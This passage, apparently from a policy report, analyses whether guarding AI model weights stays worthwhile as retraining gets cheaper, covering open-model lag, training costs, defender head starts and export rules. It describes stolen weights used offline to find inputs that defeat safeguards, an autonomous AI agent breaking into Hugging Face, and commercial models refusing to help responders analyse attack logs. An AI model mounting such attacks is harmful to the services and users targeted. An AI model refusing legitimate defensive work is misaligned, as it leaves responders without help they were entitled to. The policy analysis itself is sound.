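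AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. It also doesn't claim that open models will soon repeat the large jump in cyber skills that it saw in April 2026 with two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Several other evaluators tested GLM-5.2, which was released on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found its overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2's (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), published on a personal website, compared models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which the MIRI post also used. GLM-5.2's measured lag nearly doubles from one test to another.

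| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined benchmarks in several fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

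### Why benchmarks may understate the lag

Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern. On the public GPQA questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

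Preparation for public tests can't be the whole explanation. GLM-5.2 also scored 21% to Opus 4.8's 38% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Both models are close to the maximum on GPQA, which leaves little room for a difference. An average that includes many such tests makes the models look closer than they are on hard work.

Cloutier and colleagues found the same problem with Kimi K3, which scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks even though they preferred Fable for their daily work. Moonshot itself says K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

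Counting from release dates leaves out the time between the end of training and release, when developers test the model. Some models are never released. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable. A thief could take the weights as soon as training ended. If an open model caught up four to seven months after Fable's release, the stolen model would have been ahead of every model available for download for about 8 to 11 months.

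It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues argue that it halves with each new generation of methods. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the team regards as the first reliable agent. But they took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the team's own benchmarks. AISI also found a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. But Epoch AI's average rose to four months, from three for the period before October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2026 result that puts the leading open model 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks.

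### When the cost advantage of theft ends

Once an equal open-weight model exists, anybody can download it, and R falls to almost nothing. This can happen long before a rival could afford to train an equal model. If R in the running example falls by a factor of 8.4 a year, it is still $69 million after six months, and stealing the weights for $10 million saves $59 million. If an equal open model comes out the next day, the thief has wasted the $10 million. The break-even time of 1.4 years in the previous section applies only if every rival has to train its own model.

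A thief is then paying for a lead of some months, and to keep it he has to steal again whenever open developers catch up. If they lag by six months, he needs two thefts a year, which cost $20 million at the price in the example. A government might consider this cheap if the lead mattered in a conflict. Somebody who only needs a model above a certain level of skill can wait for open models to reach that level.

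Anyone who waits must still pay to run a model, but open models can be cheap to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated attacks using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An open-weight model can replace a stolen one only if it has the skill the thief wanted and someone chooses to publish its weights. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta, once the leading advocate of open weights, has moved towards closed releases. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, a stolen model would keep its cost advantage until rivals could train an equal one for less than a theft would cost.

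## Who benefits when training gets cheaper

If nobody publishes the weights of an equal model, a rival has to train one. Training gets several times cheaper each year on average, but the reproduction cost (R) can fall quickly for one rival and hardly at all for another. Better methods may be secret, may help only developers with large budgets, or may be useless to somebody who can't get chips.

### The access effect and the performance effect

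Pilz and colleagues write the two conversions described earlier, from money to operations and from operations to performance, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on compute, f_h is hardware price-performance, f_a is algorithmic efficiency, and p is performance, such as accuracy at predicting text.

Improvements in hardware (f_h) or algorithms (f_a) make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also increase the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. The same progress that makes last year's model affordable to a small company therefore also lets the biggest spender train a better one.

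They illustrate this with three kinds of actor: a large investor that tries to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small group. A model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. For simplicity, they first assume that budgets stay constant, everybody has the same chips and methods, and each actor can use only the models it trains.

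Pilz and colleagues give no figures for this example, so those in the table are illustrative. In the table, reaching Capability X initially costs $800 million, and this cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, the cautious rate used earlier.

| Actor | Budget for one model | Reaches Capability X after |
|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $200 million | 1.0 year |
| Secondary actor | $20 million | 2.6 years |
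| Small group | $100,000 | 6.3 years |

When the secondary actor reaches Capability X, the large investor can train a model that would have cost $8 billion at the starting prices, ten times as much as Capability X did. The large investor started with ten times the secondary actor's budget, and equal access to better chips and methods doesn't change that ratio. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and will keep a lead while those capabilities spread.

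Some specialised models are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3. If a dangerous capability needs only a model of that size, a small group could train one early, and stealing the weights would save it little.

### Performance ceilings

A lead in performance matters only while better performance is useful. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and Pilz and colleagues consider further progress on that task insignificant. When performance is already that close to its limit, cheaper training gives the leader almost nothing new, while everyone else continues to catch up.

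Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that language models could converge in performance even if some developers spend far more on training. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both have the same chips and methods. By their formula, the difference in the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the second developer would be spending $336 million on a run, but its advantage would be less than half its peak.

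The date of the peak depends on how quickly extra compute stops helping. Under an older estimate of that rate, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also looked for convergence in real benchmark scores, but the data were inconclusive. Among models of a fixed size, the distance to the leader seemed to be constant or growing.

A year later, a group that included the same three researchers showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the result depends on the measure. They prove that a large spender's lead must eventually vanish on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a limit, the lead generally lasts unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

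Suppose a task has many steps, and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. The table shows a leader whose error rate falls faster than a follower's.

| Date | Model | Errors per step | Success on a ten-step task | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Follower | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Early | Leader | 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |
| Later | Follower | 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |
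| Later | Leader | 0.001% | 99.99% | 69,300 steps |

People who need ten-step tasks done will soon hardly notice which model they are using, but those who want to hand over the longest possible projects will find that the follower has fallen further behind, even though each model's error rate is the same in both cases.

Harmful uses differ in the same way. Guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure requires a certain level of skill, and a model well above that level may add little. Fogelson and colleagues expect many developers to reach such thresholds eventually. But an attacker facing an active defender may always want a better model than the defender's, since even a small lead can decide such a contest. We can learn a good deal about the first danger from R for an old model, but much less about the second.

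### Secret methods and leaks

Pilz and colleagues then drop the assumption that everyone has the same methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods spread only through leaks, staff who change employers, or independent discovery. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less than outside customers pay.

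In the formula, each developer therefore has its own f_a and f_h. Mertens and colleagues estimated these differences relative to small, little-known developers. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as those developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. These factors reflect everything that distinguishes a company's models, including its data and any other models it learned from, not just secret algorithms. Several are also imprecise.

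Know-how seems to matter most below the frontier. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the best model was at first Meta's Llama 2 70B and later OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The growth in training compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than they observed between the two. GPT-4.5 was rather inefficient for an OpenAI model.

A leaked method can lower a rival's R even if nobody accesses the weights. In the running example, the developer spent $200 million on its final run and $800 million on earlier research. Suppose that run used a secret method that cuts the necessary compute by two-thirds. A rival that doesn't know the method would need a $600 million run. If it also had to repeat a quarter of the research, at $200 million, its R would be $800 million.

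Now an engineer joins the rival and brings the method. The rival's final run costs $200 million, and perhaps it has to repeat only a twentieth of the research, at $40 million, so its R falls to $240 million. If stealing the weights costs $10 million, the rival's cost gap shrinks from $790 million to $230 million.

The saving on research can be substantial even when the method is simple to describe. Gregory Allen told a US House committee that DeepSeek ran hundreds of experiments before V3's final run. Someone who learns the results doesn't have to pay for those experiments. DeepSeek lowered R for every competent developer by publishing its methods, whereas a private leak lowers it only for whoever receives the information.

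A leaked training method improves every later model its holder trains, while stolen weights become outdated. A rival with plenty of chips might therefore prefer the method, but one without a training cluster could do very little with it.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some methods help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models using either the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, or the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher accuracy.

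The team also removed several newer refinements from the Transformer, such as its way of tracking word order. This made the model less efficient by roughly the same factor at every size they tested. The individual gains over the LSTM multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but the models with all the changes achieved 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the trends to the much larger training runs of 2023, and estimate that methods at that scale had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to the Transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over the same period.

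If new methods behave in the same way, the performance effect favours those who already spend the most. Suppose a method cuts training costs by a factor of 2 for a group with a $100,000 budget and by a factor of 10 for a laboratory with $200 million. The laboratory's budget is 2,000 times the group's, but with the new method it buys the equivalent of 10,000 times as much training.

Gundlach and colleagues show that measured progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. By their extrapolation, recent Transformers get about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs because developers keep making them bigger, but they show no yearly improvement relative to earlier Transformers. The 63% gain therefore doesn't help a rival who wants to match a Transformer.

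This casts the most doubt on the estimate that compute falls threefold each year, which is based on models dating back to 2012. The higher estimates use models from 2023 onwards, nearly all of them Transformers, so the move away from LSTMs can't explain those estimates.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the study behind the threefold estimate, finds it plausible that gains depend on scale. But he calls the extrapolation heroic because it extends results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. Ho also attributes much of the progress to training data, on which Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments. Models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains come from scaling up.

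Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may understate the effect. They assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's weights for each token. Forethought cites two other studies that found larger gains, 7-fold and 20-fold, which also grew with compute. It expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reinforce its successes, but it found no conclusive evidence for this.

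Large developers have probably gained more from new training methods than small developers have, though nobody has measured the difference at the scale of a frontier model.

### Shortages of chips and engineers

A better training method multiplies the compute a developer has, so a developer with few chips gains less from it. Having few chips also slows the developer's research. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains in an analysis of DeepSeek, more chips allow more experiments, more generated training data and wider use of the finished model.

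Some people argued that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 showed that US export controls on chips had failed or even backfired, but the timing makes this hard to judge. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, date the first real restrictions to October 2023, and Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek acquired most of the chips it trained on while selling them to China was still legal. A commentary in The Wire China adds that if scarce compute produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field.

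DeepSeek's own later reports give more direct evidence. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) claims that the company's model matches GPT-5 on reasoning tests but knows less about the world than leading closed models, which it attributes to less training compute. The model also tends to need more tokens than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro for answers of the same quality, which raises its running cost (U). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the newer model has better general knowledge than any other open model but still falls short of Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the gap between Chinese and American models may be widening.

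These reports fit the view that clever methods can make up for missing chips more easily in some skills than in others. They don't show that chip controls can permanently prevent a developer from gaining a capability. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, on measures with an upper limit, controls only delay a developer whose chips and methods continue to improve.

Skilled engineers are scarce as well. Spreading a training run across thousands of chips is difficult, and the companies with the largest budgets can attract many of the people who know how to do it. Even a published method may not work at first. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with one older training technique unless they processed the text in small batches, and they note that the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers well. R includes the cost of gaining this experience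 for a team that lacks it.

### A fixed model and a moving frontier

Matching a particular past model gets cheaper over time, but matching the best model of the day can get more expensive because its developer keeps spending more. Claims that AI is getting cheaper and claims that it is getting more expensive are therefore often both correct.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts that in December 2024, less than two years after GPT-4's release, DeepSeek reported training a model at GPT-4's level for $5.6 million. That was a fourteenth of the rental cost of GPT-4's final run. Early in 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, whose final run cost about five times as much as GPT-4's, so a company that could afford to match GPT-4 was still far from being able to afford GPT-4.5.

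To see both trends in the running example, suppose the cost of reproducing today's $200 million model falls by a factor of 4.2 a year and spending on the best new model grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate at which the cost of the largest training runs rose from 2016. The last column assumes that stealing the newest weights always costs $10 million.

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Cost of matching the newest model | Cost gap for the newest model |
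|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $200 million | $190 million |
| 1 | $48 million | $480 million | $470 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $1,150 million | $1,140 million |
| 3 | $2.7 million | $2,760 million | $2,750 million |

After three years, training today's model would cost a seventieth of what it does now, so stealing its weights would no longer save any money. Training the newest model at that point would cost 14 times what training today's model costs now, and stealing its weights would save far more than a thief could save now. The newer model would also stay worth stealing for longer. At the same rate of decline, its R would take 3.9 years to reach $10 million, compared with 2.1 years for today's model.

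A rival that can spend $50 million on each model would match today's model in about a year. In the second year it would be 1.4 years behind the frontier, and in the third 1.7 years, even though its models kept improving. If the leader's spending stopped growing, the rival would stay about one year behind.

Real followers have done better than this. Open-weight models are only months behind, partly because their developers' budgets have grown and they can learn from the leaders' published work and outputs. Frontier spending also grows unevenly, as GPT-5's smaller training run showed. The third-year figures depend on both trends continuing, which is far from certain.

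### Who gains most from a copy

A state that wants a model near the frontier but can't buy enough advanced chips has the most to gain from stealing one. Suppose its developers have 20,000 such chips, about as many as SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and High-Flyer. Repeating GPT-4.5's final training run would occupy all of them for more than a year, at the midpoints of Epoch AI's estimates. A stolen model the size of Kimi K3 would run on 32 older chips, and the state could use the rest for inference or its own research.

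A state short of chips may have an intelligence service that can steal a model's weights. The shortage would still limit how widely the state could use the model, so it would gain most from uses that need few copies, such as searching for flaws in an adversary's software.

A rival laboratory with its own cluster gains less from stealing weights. It can train a similar model, its engineers already know much of the recipe, and it may be able to learn from the leader's model by paying for access. Theft would mainly save it time, along with the cost of rediscovering the leader's secret methods. It would also run a large legal risk if it sold a stolen model to the public. For such a laboratory, a leaked training method may be worth more than the weights.

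A criminal group has the most to gain relative to its means, because it could never pay $200 million for a training run but could easily afford to run a few copies of the model. It is also the least able to steal the model. RAND assumes that criminal syndicates can spend up to $1 million on an operation, a tenth of the theft cost in the example. At the cautious rate, the cost of retraining today's model would take 3.7 years to fall to $1 million, and the group would still need engineers who could do it. Until then, its best chances of getting such a model are bribing an insider, using an equally capable open-weight model, or downloading a copy that someone else has stolen and put online.

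## What guarding weights achieves when others can retrain

Guarding a model's weights prevents only theft, so a criminal group or a rival state may still get an equally capable model in other ways. Weight security therefore delays them, and the length of the delay depends on how soon they can get such a model without stealing it.

### The fastest route sets the delay

An actor gets a capability as soon as any one route succeeds:

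time to access = the shortest of (time to steal, time to retrain, time until an equal open-weight model)

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a model of release decisions on this rule and also counts distillation and access bought through intermediaries as routes. A route counts only if it gives the actor an adequate substitute for the actor's purpose. For instance, an AI model that can find software flaws may still be unable to carry out a whole intrusion.

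Suppose an actor can spend $10 million to get the model in the running example. At the cautious rate of decline, retraining will cost that much after 25 months. With the developer's present security, the actor needs 6 months to steal the weights, and better security would raise this to 18 months.

| Equal open-weight model appears after | Access with present security | Access with better security | Time gained |
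|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 10 months | 6 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 5 months | 5 months | 5 months | None |

In the first row, theft is still the fastest route after the improvement, so the developer gains the full year. Even perfect security would gain only 19 months, because by then the actor could afford to retrain. In the last row, the actor has no reason to steal the weights. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months on several tests, so the lower rows are realistic for any capability that open developers are pursuing.

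Nobody knows these times in advance, so Commey gives each route a constant chance of success per year, and the rates add up. If theft succeeds once a year on average and the other routes together once every two years, the expected wait is 1 ÷ 1.5 years, or 8 months. Preventing theft entirely would triple the wait to 24 months. If the other routes instead succeed three times a year, preventing theft lengthens the wait only from 3 months to 4. The formula assumes that the routes are independent, but a leaked training method could speed up both a rival's retraining and the next open model.

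An attacker can also choose which developer to steal from. Suppose three companies hold equal models, and an attacker has a 20% chance each year of stealing each one. The attacker then has a 49% chance of getting at least one model in a year. That chance falls only to 37% if one company cuts its own risk to 2%, but to 6% if all three do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly says that some protections lose much of their social value unless they are broadly applied.

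### Whose access the delay affects

Keeping a model from the public delays only those who have no other way to get an equally capable one. An intelligence agency may have several ways, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have none. Commey points out that restriction can therefore hold back defenders more than the attackers it targets. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* likewise calls the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model excessive and probably bad for security in the long run.

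Weight security has a smaller downside than this suggests, because a developer can guard the weights and still let defenders use the model through an interface. But defenders may not get the help they need through that interface. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, and the staff finished the work with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens. Commey suggests that providers could prepare an emergency mode for identified responders without publishing any weights.

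Commey's simulations also suggest that much of the benefit of restricting access comes from stopping people with few skills and no alternative. He compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Strictly controlled access came out best in 25% of the cases in which sophisticated attackers were slowest to find a substitute, and in 13% of those in which they were fastest. The amount of misuse by opportunists, people who would act only if access were easy, made a larger difference. Strict control came out best in 2.5% of the cases with the least such misuse and in 38% of those with the most. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities.

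### A fixed danger level and a relative lead

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at a fixed level of capability from policies aimed at the frontier. How long weight security remains useful depends on which kind of policy it serves. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid is dangerous from the day it reaches that level, whether or not better models exist. Matching that model gets cheaper every year, so access to the capability eventually spreads.

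Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent ban on access to a given level of AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective over time.

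If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, each new model renews the reason to guard weights. Suppose a rival would steal every new model on its first day if it could, and would otherwise wait six months for an open equivalent. Good security delays the rival's access to any one dangerous capability by only six months, but it keeps the rival six months behind for as long as the developer protects every new model, even as old models become cheaper to match.

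Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and court cases as examples of contests where a slightly better model can bring much larger rewards. Military and intelligence uses may be similar. Toner accepts that controls can work for such purposes. Export rules can't stop someone from assembling eight graphics processors in a basement, but they might limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

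### Preparing for a capability to spread

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for keeping catastrophic capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models, and build safeguards into the models. They consider it irresponsible to publish the weights of any model that can help create weapons of mass destruction, such as one with expert-level knowledge of virology.

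Toner agrees that such models could make mass-casualty attacks easier and that some groups would attempt them, but she objects to the word "indefinitely". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear non-proliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium, but a capability that gets cheaper to reproduce every year has no equally lasting bottleneck.

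Toner proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do, and ends when the capability becomes widely available. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as more developers enter the field, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

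Many of the measures Toner lists don't involve AI. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Vaccines that work against many strains would help even if nobody knew which pathogen an attacker would choose. She presents these as a sketch, since she is not a specialist in either field.

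Weight security can lengthen the buffer by delaying its end, and Toner supports limited delays for that reason. Better testing can also make the buffer longer, because it lets the buffer start earlier. OpenAI had already reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had begun and that work on defences should start.

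Developers can guard weights and prepare society for advanced AI at the same time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out a Google DeepMind plan that combines weight security with "societal readiness", for example using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly.

### Whether defenders finish in time

A head start protects people only if defenders put a defence in place before attackers get a substitute. Commey calculates the probability of this as

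P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders complete their protection, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the number of years before public release. In one of his examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4), and the developer holds the model back for one year. The defenders finish first only 11% of the time. Holding the model back forever would raise this to just one in nine, because the attackers would still find a substitute.

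To see what weight security could add, suppose theft accounts for one quarter of the attackers' rate in that example.

| Change | μ | λ | Defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 4 | 11% |
| Developer prevents all theft | 0.5 | 3 | 14% |
| Defenders work twice as fast | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 25% |

Under these assumptions, doubling the speed of defence helps three times as much as perfect weight security. If attackers relied mainly on theft, perfect weight security would help more.

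The release of Mythos in April 2026 was an attempt to give defenders a head start. Just Security reports that Anthropic gave 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software. At least one outside group had already gained unauthorised access through a vendor. That group apparently used the model without taking its weights, so even perfect weight security might not have stopped it.

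Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that Mythos and similar models have sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities more than their repair. Somebody still has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, and get users to install it. A Lawfare analysis of adaptation buffers compares them to Covid-19 lockdowns, which gained time but had to be followed by a vaccine. It suggests building AI patching tools and distributing them to defenders who have little money. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the US Congress fund open-source maintainers, small businesses and local utilities.

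Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related harm. They also report industry-linked funding commitments in the tens of millions of dollars, less than developers spend on a single leading model.

### When a few months matter

Delaying the spread of a capability can reduce harm even if defenders work no faster. Suppose a capability will spread in 6 months and defenders will finish their work in 30. The public is exposed for 24 months. If better security delays the spread by 6 months, the exposure falls to 18 months. This reduction occurs only if the defenders' schedule doesn't depend on when the capability spreads. If they start when it spreads and need 24 months, the exposure still lasts 24 months but begins later.

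Such a reduction is worth most where attack is easier than defence. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* explains that a cyber attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to secure the whole system. The imbalance may be worse in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. A defender's better model would then help little, but delaying the weaker model's spread would still postpone the danger.

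Fast progress also makes a short lead more valuable. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities double every four months, and an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. If both figures hold, Chinese models have less than a third of the capability of American ones on that measure.

Despite these arguments for delay, guarding weights doesn't slow the other routes to comparable models. According to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers from a joint warning by the cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that they no longer think anyone can confine these capabilities to well-meaning users. If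 a danger is so one-sided that no preparation could help, guarding one developer's weights would only postpone it. Governments would then have to restrict who may train such models, a step that Pilz and colleagues think might become necessary.

Toner concedes much of the case for urgency. She doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, and she doesn't apply her argument to AI systems that escape human control. She also finds that many people who call for non-proliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two, which she supports too. The remaining disagreement is largely about how intrusive a government should be to gain a few more months. Securing weights is one of the less intrusive ways to do that, because most of the burden falls on a handful of companies.

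### Safeguards and monitoring

Some reasons to guard weights would apply even if training were free. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and block accounts, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without these controls. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves don't face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy models safely.

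Cheap retraining weakens this reason considerably, because a person who trains their own model controls it as fully as a thief does, and may control it better. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can make a model ten times as resistant to later tampering as adding safeguards after training. Someone who steals a model trained this way would have to teach it the missing knowledge, while a rival who trains one from the start can leave the material in.

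The gap between training and copying is also a weaker reason to guard weights when someone publishes an equally capable model. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. For that skill, a thief would have gained very little by stealing the closed model. However, the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts, so the test may have been too easy to show differences between them.

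Until an equally capable open model exists, safeguards still protect the public from people who could run stolen weights but lack the engineers to train a model. If a thief put the weights online, all these people would get an unmonitored copy at once.

### Leaks that nobody can undo

A developer that guards its weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they leak. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can remove a leaked model, which hinders casual users, but determined ones will find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also fix a fault at once for everyone who uses the model on its servers, but it can't make people with a leaked copy install the fix.

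This matters more because nobody fully knows what a model can do when it comes out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that later improvements can raise a model's capabilities well beyond what the initial tests showed. If that happens, a developer that has guarded the weights can still withdraw the model.

Cheap retraining limits how long the option is useful. If the weights leak in the first month and an equally capable open model appears in the sixth, the leak gives the public access five months early. Once the open model is out, recalling every stolen copy would achieve almost nothing. If nobody reproduces the capability for years, the same leak is far more serious. A developer seldom knows which case applies, so it has good reason to be cautious with a model that is clearly ahead of all others.

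### Files and ideas

RAND argues that a large file in a few known places is easier to guard than knowledge in many people's heads, which engineers keep when they leave a company. This practical argument doesn't depend on the price of training either.

Technical protections also work better for weight files than for training methods. Gekker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof modules, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists models that run only on specific hardware, which would make a leaked copy hard to use elsewhere. The latter paper treats securing training methods as a separate task, and no comparable protection exists for a method that somebody has understood.

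Cheaper training doesn't make weights harder to guard, but it makes guarding them less useful. A rival that knows the training method but can't afford a $200 million run still needs the weights. If the run costs $2 million, that rival may be able to train a model itself. The ease of guarding weights is therefore a good reason to start with them, but it doesn't justify guarding only the weights.

### Attacks on the original model

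Even when retraining is cheap, a thief can use stolen weights to find ways to attack the original model. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring makes the search harder. An exact copy should be a much better guide than a similar model. A thief could try millions of inputs on his own machines until some defeated the safeguards, then use those inputs against the developer's service or its customers' software. Training an equally capable model would be a poor substitute for the theft, because that model would have different weights and many different weaknesses. The stolen copy would remain useful for this purpose as long as the developer kept the original in service.

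## How rules built on the cost gap hold up as it changes

Guarding weights achieves less once other developers can match a model, so a rule that requires it must specify which models it covers and when the protection ends. The clearest example of a rule built on the cost gap is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, used it to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. BIS never enforced the rule and removed it in November 2026, but it is still a good test of how such a rule holds up as training gets cheaper.

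### The reasoning behind the rule

Like RAND, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) contrasts weights with a model's architecture and code, which developers often publish and outsiders can sometimes reverse-engineer. Producing the weights of an advanced model takes vast amounts of data and thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. BIS concluded that a hostile government or group couldn't use a model without its weights, even if it had every other part.

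BIS also worried that thieves would remove a model's safeguards, and that a single leak could spread everywhere, since anyone can copy and send weights with basic computer technology. It gave the example of a terrorist organisation gaining permanent access to everything a model can do.

This argument depends little on the price of training. According to BIS, hostile actors can't train their own models because they lack the chips, and the same rule restricted exports of those chips. The controls on weights and chips depended on each other, because a rival with enough chips could train a model instead of copying one, and copying a model would remove the need for chips to train it. BIS was therefore trying to keep the reproduction cost (R) too high for particular countries, whatever it was for everyone else. This argument holds up better than one based on dollars, but better methods also reduce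 the number of chips a rival needs.

### What the rule covered

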